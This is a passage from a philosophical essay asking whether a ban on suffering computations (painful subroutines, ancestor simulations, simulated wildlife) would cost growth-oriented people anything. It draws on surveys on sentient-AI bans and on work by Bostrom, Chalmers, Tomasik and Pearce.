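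For an algorithm that needs 100 units of computing, this means the painless version could need anywhere from 115 to 1,615. We can't tell from the width of that range how many real algorithms fall inside it. If engineers learn to make painless algorithms almost as efficient as painful ones, most could need fewer than 115 units. The growth-oriented side would then have much less to offer in a trade, as the table shows for a painful algorithm that needs 100 units and causes 15 units of suffering.

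| Computing needed by the painless algorithm | L | A ban costs something if w is below | Cost of a ban at w = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 100 | 6.7 | 85 |
| 120 | 20 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |

At 101 units, only someone almost indifferent to suffering would still prefer the painful algorithm. Most growth-oriented people would have nothing left to concede.

They would also have their own reasons to look for more efficient painless algorithms. Suppose research could reduce the painless version's needs from 120 units to 105. Someone with w = 1 would then switch, losing 5 units and avoiding 15 units of suffering, for a net gain of 10 each time the job ran. If it ran a trillion times, almost any research budget would be worth it. Subroutines are most worrying when they run on a huge scale, which is also when improving them brings the largest gain. That incentive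 is a serious problem for anyone who expects the concession to stay valuable.

It isn't decisive, because people may not do what their stated values recommend. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* expresses doubt that our robot descendants would adopt painless designs for altruistic reasons, even if they were possible. Some substitutes may also still have serious drawbacks, however hard people look for better ones. Tomasik imagines AIs at war that plan by simulating huge numbers of possible battles. Accurate simulations would need a lot of detail, perhaps enough for the simulated combatants to suffer. An AI that left out this detail to spare them might predict its enemy badly and lose the war, so L could be enormous for that AI.

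An early ban would have to cover these cases before anyone knew how common they were. Suppose a painless version of some future algorithm has a 90 percent chance of needing only 1 extra unit and a 10 percent chance of needing 200. The suffering is again 15 units and w is 1. The ban makes no difference if the painless version needs 1 extra unit, but it causes a loss of 185 if that version needs 200, so the expected loss from promising now is 18.5 units. A growth-oriented person could therefore be fairly confident that they would never want to run the painful version and still give something up by promising not to.

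## Whether the people who would shape the future share the aversion

The calculations so far assume that the growth-oriented side would act on the weight it says it gives to suffering. But the people who end up running a civilization spread across many star systems might care much less about suffering than today's growth-oriented philosophers do. Or they might hate suffering but leave painful programs running anyway, because nobody has checked them or replacing them is a nuisance.

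Either possibility would make a ban more useful to the suffering-focused side. People with a low w would make a real concession. Careless people with a high w would lose nothing by their own values, but a ban would still prevent suffering.

### Public support for a ban on sentient AI

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a research organization, has asked American adults whether they agree with a worldwide ban on developing sentient robots or AIs. About 58 percent agreed in the first AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 24 percent.

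Agreement rose to 62 percent in 2023. The institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but the latest published figures are from November and December 2024. In that wave, 66 percent of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people supported the ban, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026). The paper also reports 57 percent support among 1,510 people surveyed through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

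A ban on sentient AI is much broader than a ban on suffering computations, since it would also stop anyone from creating happy digital minds. For many growth-oriented people that would be a huge loss, but many respondents may have thought they were giving up nothing. Only 35 percent of the representative sample believed sentient AI was possible, while 25 percent believed it wasn't and 40 percent weren't sure.

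Some supporters may also have wanted to protect people from AI rather than AI from suffering. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* and found that 59 percent thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 14 percent disagreed. In the 2021 AIMS data, people who were more cautious about developing AI tended to be less concerned about future sentient AI.

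Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a government ban, with 31 percent of the public in favor and 41 percent against. Among those who took a side, support was 43 percent, still well below the 57 percent in the AIMS Prolific sample. Both samples came from Prolific, so the platform doesn't explain the gap, but the wording might. People who have rarely thought about a question often give unstable answers, and these surveys are a poor guide to what anyone would choose centuries from now.

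The same study included 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues, and they were less cautious than the public. Among the researchers, 17 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 41 percent of the public. Government bans were opposed by 66 percent of the researchers. These researchers are closer than the public to the people who might build digital minds, but only about 6 percent of those who received an invitation took part.

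Both groups also said how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median answer was 67 percent for the public and 65 percent for the researchers. The algorithm in the previous section's uncertain case had only a 10 percent chance of having experiences, so most respondents would presumably give its possible pain no weight. For them, a ban that covered such cases would be a real concession, even if they cared a great deal about suffering they were sure of.

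### Metzinger's moratorium

In a 2021 paper on artificial suffering, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Researchers would use the time to work out which kinds of artificial experience, if any, people should allow, and could then loosen or extend the ban.

No government has adopted anything like this. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, knew of no government or international body with even a plan for the arrival of digital minds. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about a similar moratorium lasting until 2040. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favor. Supporters thought it would buy time to prepare and might indirectly make AI safer. Opponents worried that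 it would delay integrating safety measures, or that people would create digital minds later, when more was at stake.

Those objections are compatible with caring about digital suffering. People with growth-oriented views would also lose very little directly from a moratorium, because a delay of a few decades is tiny compared with the billions of years they hope to fill. So the experts' reactions are weak evidence about how they would respond to a permanent ban that applied only to suffering. The sample also probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important.

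Some people in the field prefer to let the research continue under voluntary standards. The review *Digital minds in 2025* mentions an open letter from the company Conscium calling for responsible approaches to research that could create conscious machines.

### How much weight people give to suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, measured something close to w. In one experiment, they asked American participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, participants thought about 76 percent would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. That is roughly three happy people for each unhappy one, or a suffering weight of about 3.

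The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment with 278 people, the researchers described both feelings as mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to about 62 percent, a weight of about 1.6. But the most common answer was 51 percent, a weight barely above 1.

That difference matters for the algorithm in the last section, which caused 15 units of suffering and could be replaced with a painless version by giving up 20 units. Someone with a weight of 1.6 would switch to the painless version without a ban. Someone who answered 51 percent would keep the painful one, and would lose about 4 units under a ban. If switching meant giving up 100 units, even a person with a weight of 3 would keep the painful one.

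The researchers also asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On average, participants thought adding an extremely unhappy person was about as bad as adding an extremely happy person was good. This again suggests a weight close to 1.

People may be more reluctant when they have to create the suffering themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study by the same researchers, in which 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. A few very large answers can raise an average like this. But if it reflects what most people think, the weight they give to suffering when creating new worlds is around the level at which Gloor calls a view clearly downside-focused.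 Pushing the button is also closer to what a civilization does when it starts a simulation.

However, most of these people may not be growth-oriented. When Caviola and colleagues compared civilizations of different sizes, participants generally preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people. The researchers had told participants to assume no overpopulation or shortage of resources, though some may have worried about these anyway. When the populations were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller one more strongly as the numbers rose.

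People who want to fill galaxies are unusual, and they may also give suffering an unusual weight. In a 2017 survey cited by the Center for Reducing Suffering, the Future of Life Institute asked 14,866 people what a future civilization should strive for. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim, but only about a third ranked it first.

### Factory farming as a test

Respondents didn't have to give up anything to answer these questions, so factory farming is a better test of what people do when avoiding suffering requires a sacrifice. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, support for protecting AI systems with subjective experience was closer to support for protecting businesses than to the much higher support for protecting animals. Yet 90 percent of the representative AIMS sample in 2024 described themselves as meat-eaters, and only 3 percent as vegetarian or vegan.

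This doesn't prove they are hypocrites. Some, like Paul in Ord's example, don't think animals matter morally. Others may object to factory farms but not to killing animals, and find it hard to tell where their meat comes from. Giving up meat also means changing what one eats every day, while a company could switch to a painless algorithm without its customers noticing. But customers wouldn't notice the painful algorithm either, so it might take a long time for anyone to demand the change.

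There may already be a similar gap for AI. In 2023, 71 percent of respondents to the AIMS survey agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only 38 percent supported legal rights for it. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found that moral concern for animal-like companion robots had risen since 2021, while support for welfare standards for sentient AI had fallen slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. They warn that if concern for AIs grows without practical support, sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals, which people recognize as sentient but don't adequately protect.

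The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to lead the creation of digital minds, and were split on whether people would create them on purpose or as a by-product. They expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare by a wide margin. Even so, they leaned slightly toward expecting digital minds' welfare to be positive overall. The pessimists pointed to neglect in design, mistreatment and suffering during training.

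### Whether convenience will favor painless methods

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a well-known online essay that had appeared by July 2017, argues that factory farming exists because people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep chickens in terrible conditions because it is the easiest way to get cheap, tasty food, and would happily eat meat grown without an animal if it were cheaper. Cars and trucks have already spared horses and mules much misery. The essay concludes that if the most efficient technologies don't involve suffering, progress will gradually get rid of it, even if people never become kinder.

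In the test for a concession, the essay predicts that L will fall to about zero, so even a very small w is enough. It also notes that some consumers pay extra for products they believe are less cruel, while no large group pays extra for cruelty.

But the essay's own account of chicken farming shows that technology can also make cruelty cheaper. Farmers once had to let chickens outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiency, so the old method was kinder partly because crueler ones didn't work as well. Synthetic vitamins then let farmers keep the birds indoors all their lives, and antibiotics let them pack the birds closely together.

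In the comments, one reader suggests that someone who wants a realistic role-playing game might find it easiest to fill it with conscious characters. Another thinks suffering might be connected to learning, in which case the most efficient program could be one that suffers. The author would find it surprising if learning required suffering. Evidence from today's farms can't settle these disagreements about whether painless programs will be harder to make or less efficient.

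Another objection in the comments is that the future may not be recognizably human. One commenter puts the chance that its values will be alien to ours at perhaps more than 80 percent. If half of those futures are bad overall, the chance of a bad future is at least 40 percent. The author replies that alien futures might be roughly neutral on average, while futures shaped by human values would be good, so the future could still be good in expectation.

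### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik is more pessimistic. In an essay he last updated in July 2019, he gave a personal estimate of 70 percent that colonization would increase suffering. He compared ways colonization could reduce suffering with ways it could add to it. For example, colonists might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found animals there. We know that animals on Earth can suffer, and colonists could spread them to other planets or simulate them in vast numbers.

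Tomasik also expects colonists to use far more of the energy of stars than living things do now, and to run many more minds with it. A civilization a billion times larger than today's could cause more total suffering even if only a small fraction of its minds suffered. So even if Tomasik is right, colonists might care about suffering as much as people do now, or more.

Tomasik's doubts about who will be in charge are more relevant here. In one calculation, he gives a 50 percent chance that forces without compassion, such as a rogue AI, would take control of space colonization that starts from Earth, and he suspects this is too low. He also doubts that greater intelligence will make people or machines kinder, since many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway. If a rogue AI took over, a promise made by growth-oriented people would protect nobody, because they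 would no longer control which computations ran.

### Selection for indifference

The writer Jim Buhler argues that competition could put people who are indifferent to suffering in charge, even without a rogue AI. Suppose two groups are competing to settle the same region of space. Both value happiness equally, but one also wants to avoid suffering and the other doesn't count anything as bad. The first group has to spend time and resources making sure it doesn't cause too much suffering, while the second can expand as fast as possible. Over time, the indifferent group should come to control more of the region.

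Buhler calls the first group's handicap its disvalue penalty. If the group's fastest possible expansion would cause 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the penalty is 2/10. The indifferent group's penalty is zero because it doesn't count the suffering. The more a group cares about suffering, the more reason it has to slow down, so the most suffering-focused groups would fall furthest behind.

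Even a small handicap could matter if it compounded. Suppose the groups start out equal, and caution makes the first group 1 percent smaller relative to its rival with each wave of settlement. After 100 waves it would be about 37 percent as large as its rival, and after 500 waves less than 1 percent as large.

People who care about suffering could expand first and leave some things, such as designing happy minds, until the race was over. Buhler thinks they couldn't postpone everything, since suffering subroutines might be useful during the expansion itself, and preparing for conflict with other civilizations would also take time. They might also want to guard against losing their values along the way. They could instead join the indifferent group and argue for more caution from within, but Buhler expects that group to push them out if they slow it down, or to keep only those who stop arguing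 for caution.

The size of the effect depends partly on L. If painless algorithms needed only slightly more computing, avoiding suffering might not slow expansion at all, because travel between stars takes so long. Buhler is deeply uncertain about the size of the effect and claims only that it would favor indifference, all else being equal. A single government that controlled all the settlers could also stop the indifferent ones from getting ahead.

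Without such a government, a growth-oriented group could lose far more than L − wS under a ban. A group that kept the promise while its rivals ran whatever computations they liked might gradually lose territory to them, along with the happy lives it had hoped to create there. The suffering-focused side would also be worse off, because the group that had agreed to protect its interests would control less and less of the future.

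## Simulations of history and of ancestors

A ban on suffering computations would be a real concession if growth-oriented people want faithful simulations of the past. A different algorithm might do the work of a painful subroutine painlessly, but a historical simulation is harder to replace. Someone who wants to simulate the fourteenth century may want it as it was, including the suffering caused by the plague, and a painless version could not reproduce that.

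An ancestor simulation is a simulation of past people that is detailed enough for them to be conscious. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. A civilization with many such computers could therefore create a huge amount of suffering even if only a few of its members were interested in running ancestor simulations.

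### Why people might want to replay the past

*Historical Simulations* (Jenkins, 2006) predicts that a future society will very likely want to run large numbers of completely realistic replays, and that it will overcome any ethical or legal obstacles. Jenkins's message *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006) mentions four uses: reflective nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of AI, and backing up civilization in perilous times.

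Suffering isn't the goal of any of these uses. People who are nostalgic for the past usually leave out its pain. A backup of a mind can stay in storage until someone needs it, and it feels nothing while it isn't running. Testing an AI is a harder case, because an AI that could tell the simulated people were puppets might treat them differently from real ones. But even then, the testers want realistic behavior, and any suffering is a by-product.

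Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that simulations with adjustable starting conditions would be ideal for finding out how history could have gone differently. To learn what caused the First World War, researchers would run a very large number of simulations and look for trends, while someone who only wanted to experience the war as entertainment would need one or a few. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests simulating many variations of the twenty-first century to see how often nuclear war breaks out, or simulating whole populations to see how their values change. Fear and grief affect what people do, so researchers would need to reproduce those effects, but they would need the feelings themselves only if nothing else produces the same behavior.

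Other people might want the replay because they think it would be good in itself for the past to exist again in full. They would want the suffering included, since a plague that hurt nobody would not recreate the real one. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) imagines the extreme case of an artist who refuses to let anyone interfere with Hitler because the work requires the Holocaust.

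Probably no one could recover the past in this sense. To replay the life of a Roman farmer, the simulators would have to know what was in the farmer's head, and nobody wrote that down. They could produce a life that fits the surviving evidence, but countless other lives would fit it too. A single replay could therefore show a historian only what might have happened.

People might also run simulations to restore the dead. *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes* (Gualeni, 2021) lists Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality*, which has "the Resurrection" in its subtitle, among the most discussed books on the idea that our universe runs on a computer. People who want their dead back want particular individuals, with their characters and memories, and have no reason to repeat a grandmother's last illness. Her memories of a hard childhood may be part of who she is, but she can remember it without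 going through it again.

However, it isn't clear that a simulated grandmother would be the same person. In *David Chalmers on Reality+*, a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, the philosopher David Chalmers says he would want to be uploaded to a computer gradually, because he would worry that a copy made all at once wouldn't be him. A person reconstructed from old letters and photographs would be a much more doubtful case. If the only way to recover someone were to rerun the life that formed them, the suffering in that life would be a means of getting them back.

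Lyons (2013) reports in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument* that fellow transhumanists said they might run simulations of their own past to see where different choices would have led. Greene imagines a computer scientist who plans to run millions of variations on her own life. Each could contain a conscious copy of her, along with friends, strangers and anyone her other choices would have hurt.

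Finally, people may think that lives like ours are worth creating, even with the pain in them. Bostrom appeals to this view when he discusses whether advanced civilizations would forbid ancestor simulations.

### Bostrom on an ethical prohibition

Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at our level die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that survive run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in one.

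Bostrom considers an ethical explanation for the second possibility. Advanced civilizations might all come to recognize a prohibition on ancestor simulations because of the suffering they inflict on the people inside. He replies that, from our current point of view, creating a human race isn't clearly wrong, and that we tend to see great ethical value in the existence of our own. He adds that even civilizations that agreed on the ethics would need a way to stop members who disagreed.

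This reply is enough for Bostrom's purpose, because the second possibility requires virtually every civilization to refrain, and a few exceptions could run an astronomical number of simulations. But it is little evidence of what most growth-oriented people would want. People can be glad that humanity exists without wanting to create it again, just as they can be glad that their grandparents lived without wanting to put them through the same war again. The choice in the reply is also between a human race and none, whereas a ban that allows painless substitutes would leave people free to create a happier human race.

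Bostrom suggests other reasons why advanced civilizations might lose interest in simulating their ancestors. They might already understand so much that the simulations would have no scientific value, or they might regard recreation as a less efficient way to get pleasure than stimulating the brain's reward centers directly. In either case they would lose little from a ban.

Gualeni thinks Bostrom dismisses the prohibition too quickly. He points to a growing academic literature on what people owe to artificial beings, and proposes that a technologically advanced civilization is likely to be morally advanced too. He thinks such a civilization would consider it a basic duty to respect the autonomy and integrity of any being with interests of its own. But a trend among academics is weak evidence about distant civilizations. Gualeni also sets aside the possibility of cruel or careless simulators,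 partly because he finds it philosophically uninteresting.

Other estimates are less hopeful. Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is only about a 5 percent chance that humans will prevent their widespread use with a universally enforced ban. He puts the chance that people will run them on a large scale intentionally at about 60 percent, and the chance that they will do so without realizing the minds are conscious at about 40 percent, though both could happen. *Précis of Reality+*, by Chalmers, says that one reason simulated people might not outnumber unsimulated people is that simulators might avoid creating conscious simulations. In the interview, though, he says that many humanlike conscious simulations will more likely than not exist if they are possible.

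These forecasts cover both happy and miserable simulations, so they don't show that anyone will want to recreate suffering. But they suggest that the suffering-focused side shouldn't count on a prohibition arising by itself.

### Pearce's redescription

David Pearce, a utilitarian philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, thinks the idea of running an ancestor simulation loses its appeal once someone describes it differently. On HedWeb, he asks whether our descendants are likely to recreate Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning, all of which a faithful replay of history would include. He says a sociopath who planned a terrorist attack "in the guise of" an ancestor simulation would be locked up today. Because simulations are easy to copy, the same atrocities could happen an enormous number of times.

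The new description is accurate but incomplete, because the same replay would also recreate every wedding and friendship. We could describe having a child as creating someone who will grieve, fall ill and die, and most parents would still think they had done nothing wrong. Pearce anticipates this objection. He cites the opportunity cost of running such a world and argues that our belief that existing life is worthwhile partly reflects status quo bias. Nobody would choose to repeat their last toothache, and although we care for children with genetic diseases, we don't set out to create more of them.

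However, many people would choose to repeat a happy year that had a toothache in it if they couldn't have the year without it. So the comparison works best when the pain can be separated from the rest. Gualeni makes the related point that parents have far less control over their children's lives than software developers have over the beings they create. Parents can't choose a child who will never be seriously ill, but simulators might be able to. If simulators could get what they wanted from the twentieth century without Auschwitz, they would need another reason to include it.

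Pearce also expects more intelligent descendants to have more empathy. He finds it inconceivable that anyone who understood what it was like to be burned alive would recreate it. Tomasik's point about brilliant people who eat meat is a reason to doubt this. Pearce argues that if we can't know what such advanced beings would want, we have no particular reason to expect ancestor simulations, which are only one of a vast range of things they could do.

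Lyons concludes that a society that adopted Pearce's philosophy would be morally bound not to recreate our era, and might instead simulate people living long, blissful lives. The ban would be redundant for that society. But most growth-oriented people aren't committed to abolishing all suffering, so whether the ban would be a real concession for them depends on what they would gain from recreating our era.

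### When it is permissible to create a world

In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create or end a simulation. A simulated universe without life raises few ethical questions, and cosmologists who simulate galaxies don't need permission from an ethics board. Chalmers then imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans, who have fully functioning simulated brains, to learn how people react to torture. This is morally horrific if the simulated humans are conscious and suffer, but it may be acceptable if they aren't conscious.

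Like Bostrom and Shulman, Chalmers thinks that faithfully simulated people would be conscious and would matter as much as we do. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human. He suggests that anyone inclined to disagree imagine that we are simulated and that our simulators are making the choice.

So a growth-oriented person can't justify a painful replay by saying that its inhabitants are only simulated. But the torture case is easier to judge than a replay of history, because nothing good happens to the victims. A replay would contain many people who were glad to be alive, and someone would have to decide whether their lives make up for the suffering of the others.

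Schwitzgebel, replying to Chalmers, argues that simulators who could improve a world and chose not to would be cruel or callous. For example, they could have given Hitler a heart attack, which would have looked natural and could have prevented atrocities. He also thinks it is worse for a child to die of neglect than in an accident nobody could have foreseen. If he is right, a replay of history would be worse than the original in one respect, even if every event were the same, because the simulators would have chosen to bring back plagues that nobody designed the first time.

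Ending a simulation raises a separate problem. Researchers studying the causes of the First World War could start each run in 1910 and stop it when the war broke out, so that no simulated soldiers reached the trenches. This would avoid a great deal of suffering, but it would also mean switching off the whole simulated population, about 1.8 billion people. Chalmers says in the interview that we shouldn't indiscriminately create conscious simulated people and turn them off, and Gualeni raises the possibility that an advanced civilization would regard doing so as comparable to genocide. A ban on suffering computations wouldn't forbid painlessly ending a simulation.

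### A replay of every human life

Suppose a civilization could replay the life of everyone who has ever lived. Bostrom's rough figures are 100 billion people and 50 years per person, which gives 5 trillion years of life. Nobody knows how much happiness and suffering those years contained. If, for example, an average year contained 2 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, the whole replay would contain 10 trillion units of happiness and 5 trillion of suffering.

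A classical utilitarian would value this replay at 5 trillion units, which is better than leaving the computer idle. But if the same computer could support 5 trillion years of painless life with 3 units of happiness in each, that would be worth 15 trillion units, so the classical utilitarian would choose it anyway and lose nothing from a ban. If the past contained more suffering than happiness, they would rather leave the computer idle.

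Someone else might count happiness and suffering in the same way but also place an extra value, T, on having the true past exist again. To them the replay is worth 5 trillion plus T, so they will prefer it to the painless lives only if T is more than 10 trillion, which means valuing the truth of the replay more than all the happiness in it. If T is 12 trillion, the replay is worth 17 trillion and a ban would leave them 2 trillion worse off.

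The threshold is lower for someone who thinks the value of happiness levels off. If their civilization already has so many happy lives that more would add almost nothing, they can ignore the happiness on both sides and will want the replay whenever T exceeds the 5 trillion units of suffering.

A suffering-focused person with a suffering weight of 100 would value the replay at 10 trillion minus 500 trillion, or −490 trillion. To prevent the suffering, they would give up resources that could produce up to 500 trillion units of happiness. The lover of history with a T of 12 trillion would accept anything over 2 trillion, so there is a wide range of deals that both would accept.

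But this person probably wants only one replay, because a second copy would add nothing to the truth of the first. Without T, the second copy would be worth 5 trillion units, and the painless lives would again be better. Researchers could want far more replays. Simulating the whole world from the start of 1910 to the end of 1914 would involve about 9 billion years of life per run, so after about 560 runs the total would exceed that of the replay of all human history. Researchers would also tend to learn less from each new run, so at some point they should stop even by their own standards, though possibly only after a great deal of suffering.

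### What painless substitutes can do

Simulators might still give people some of what they want by using coarser models that contain no minds, editing the painful events out of history, or keeping the events but skipping the moments when someone would be in pain.

| Purpose | Models without minds | Edited history | Skipped moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how societies develop | Often enough | If the edits don't bias the results | If the simulators can work out what people did in the gaps |
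| Having the true past exist again | No | No | Partly |
| Restoring the dead | No | Partly, since a different life may produce a different person | Mostly |
| Creating lives like ours | No | Yes, unless hardship is part of their value | Yes, with the same exception |
| Nostalgia and entertainment | Often | Yes | Yes |

Simulations without minds are already useful. Schwitzgebel notes that today's planet-scale simulations, such as climate models, treat people only as aggregates. Saad mentions a simple 1971 model in which agents moved if they had too few neighbors of their own kind. Even a slight preference for similar neighbors produced segregated groups, and none of the agents needed a mind. Saad expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds, even in futures where simulated minds outnumber humans.

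Such models may not be enough for research that depends on how individuals think. Greene argues that simulated people who behaved like real ones would need nearly the same processing as a human mind, and so would probably be conscious. Bostrom considers "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail to fool the conscious inhabitants, but he doubts that they would necessarily need much less computation and isn't sure they are possible. Pearce is more optimistic, suggesting that simulators could reproduce our ancestors' behavior without their feelings, as we simulate the weather without getting wet. If Greene is right, the more closely researchers' models match individual behavior, the more likely they are to create someone who can suffer.

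Editing history works best for people who want to create good lives. For researchers, changing a simulation may make it useless for answering the original question, which Greene calls the relevance problem. Greene worries about changes that would stop simulated people from building their own simulations, but removing pain could cause the same problem. Soldiers who felt no fear might fight differently, and a painless famine might not start a revolution. Smaller edits could be harmless. Curing everyone's toothache in 1910 would change many later details, but researchers who vary the starting conditions anyway can tolerate that, as long as the cure doesn't make war more or less likely.

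A more radical edit would turn the people into what Chalmers calls philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any other good or bad emotion. Their history would comply with a ban on suffering. Whether it would resemble ours depends on how much people's actions came from their goals rather than their feelings. It would also contain no joy, so it wouldn't appeal to someone who wanted to create happy lives.

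Skipping the painful moments would preserve more of the original. Bostrom mentions that simulators could leave out parts of people's mental lives and give them false memories of what they would have experienced. He uses this to propose a deliberately far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions. He points out that nobody can take this solution seriously while they are in pain.

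Skipping the suffering might be the best substitute for the lover of history in the example. Suppose it removes all 5 trillion units of suffering and none of the happiness, but the gaps reduce T from 12 trillion to 9 trillion. The replay with gaps is then worth 19 trillion, compared with 17 trillion for the full replay, so they would choose it even without a ban. If T falls to 6 trillion instead, the replay with gaps is worth 16 trillion, and a ban leaves them 1 trillion worse off. Someone who cares about how the past felt to the people living in it would probably lose the most, because the gaps would fall in some of the moments they most wanted to preserve.

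Simulators who left out the suffering would still have to fill the gaps. If someone spends a night alone with a toothache, the program can probably skip to the morning and add a plausible memory. A soldier's experience of a battle is harder to skip, because what the soldier does affects everyone nearby. The program has to work out how someone in terror and pain would act and what they would later remember. If the only accurate way to do that is to run the soldier's mind through the battle, the suffering happens anyway.

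## Realism in simulated nature, stories and challenges

A simulated savanna or a game world doesn't have to match any particular events, so its makers have more freedom to leave out pain than someone recreating the First World War in simulation. Still, the people who want such worlds usually want them to be realistic, and they can mean different things by "realistic".

People who want a simulated world to be realistic may want it to look right to someone watching. A nature film does this, and so could a program that drew a convincing lion without simulating anything inside its head. Or they may want the inhabitants to behave as real ones would, even when nobody is watching. For example, if crocodiles took two antelopes at a river crossing last week, the rest of the herd should be wary of that crossing today. The most demanding version is to want the experiences to be real too, so that the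 antelope feels the warmth of the sun and the pain of the crocodile's bite.

A ban on suffering computations conflicts directly only with the wish for real experiences, and only when those experiences are bad. It also conflicts with the wish for realistic behavior if no program can produce that behavior without the feelings. The wish for a realistic appearance is the easiest to satisfy, because an observer can't see whether a simulated being has feelings.

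### Wild nature with its pain

In Tomasik's conflict over wildlife, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems and animal welfarists want to reduce suffering. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner decide the future. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. If each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

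Tomasik then supposes that the ecologists care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, and more about big, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. They could add lifelike robots that can't suffer when eaten, and simulations without suffering. If the ecologists think this is about 60 percent as good as winning, both sides get about 60 percent of the value of winning for certain, instead of a gamble worth 50 percent.

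That deal leaves 40 percent of the suffering animals in place. If the welfarists insisted on removing them all, the ecologists would have only robots and painless simulations. Unless these were worth at least 50 to the ecologists, they would do better to keep racing.

An ecologist who mainly wants to see wildlife might be satisfied, but one who wants a working ecosystem would be harder to satisfy. Tomasik thinks the robots would probably still suffer to some degree, because they would need to get by in the world. Algorithms that involve less suffering might help. Removing the predators would spare the robots the fear and pain of being eaten, and robots that didn't compete for resources could manage with simpler minds. But an ecologist might not consider a savanna without predators or competition a real savanna.

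To comply with a full ban, the designers would also have to deal with hunger, cold and disease. Tomasik points out that most wild animals die painfully soon after birth, and these short lives may be the easiest to leave out. A tadpole that dies on its first day matters to the rest of the pond mainly as food, and a program can keep track of food without simulating a tadpole's mind. Longer lives are harder to handle. A lion with an injured paw limps and hunts badly for weeks, and the program would have to simulate this behavior without making the lion feel pain.

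Ned Hettinger defends nature's painful killings, and argues for accepting the pain itself because respecting nature means "respecting the ways in which nature trades values". When a lion kills an antelope, the antelope's death keeps the lion alive. But a simulated lion runs on electricity and would do just as well if its programmers fed it an antelope that felt nothing, so no one's survival depends on the simulated antelope's pain.

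Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, calls the suffering and death that predation causes "important disvalues", but also finds a "tragic beauty" in predation. Someone with this view gives suffering some weight, and would need the beauty to outweigh it to justify the suffering. Audiences can find tragic beauty in *King Lear* although nobody on stage really goes mad or dies, but they might not find the same beauty in a hunt they knew was painless. Hettinger presents animal beauty as a reason to protect nature, however, and a further argument would be needed to show that people should create more predation.

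Raterman argues that someone can lament predation without being committed to preventing it. Everett, in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, argues that animal welfarists don't have to protect the rabbit from the fox. A person could accept both arguments and still refuse to create a rabbit for a fox to eat.

Tomasik also mentions Daniel Dennett as someone who wouldn't be content with robot animals. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett writes that he loves knowing there are bears and coyotes in the woods on his farm in Maine, though he very rarely sees them. He finds the idea of replacing them with "robot beasties" enchanting, but says he wouldn't feel "entirely compensated" for the loss. He cares that these are wild creatures descended from wild creatures, and he wants his belief that they are there to be true, neither of which has to do with pain.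 Similarly, he is delighted that there are concerts in Boston that he never hears about.

A painful simulation would be no better for Dennett than a painless one, because neither would put wild bears in his woods. A ban on suffering computations would not affect biological bears. So the nature lovers who care most about authenticity might lose very little from the ban, since they never wanted a simulation. Someone who thinks simulated animals are as good as biological ones, and wants them to live as animals do in the wild, would lose more.

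Such people may be rare, but they could want an enormous amount of simulated nature. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who wrote in 1994 that failing to spread life from star to star would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". Savage was writing about physical soil, grass and forests. But Tomasik notes that making another planet habitable would probably take thousands of years, and that many more planets could be turned into computers than could support life. For these reasons, someone with Savage's ambitions might turn to simulations.

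### Whether good stories need pain

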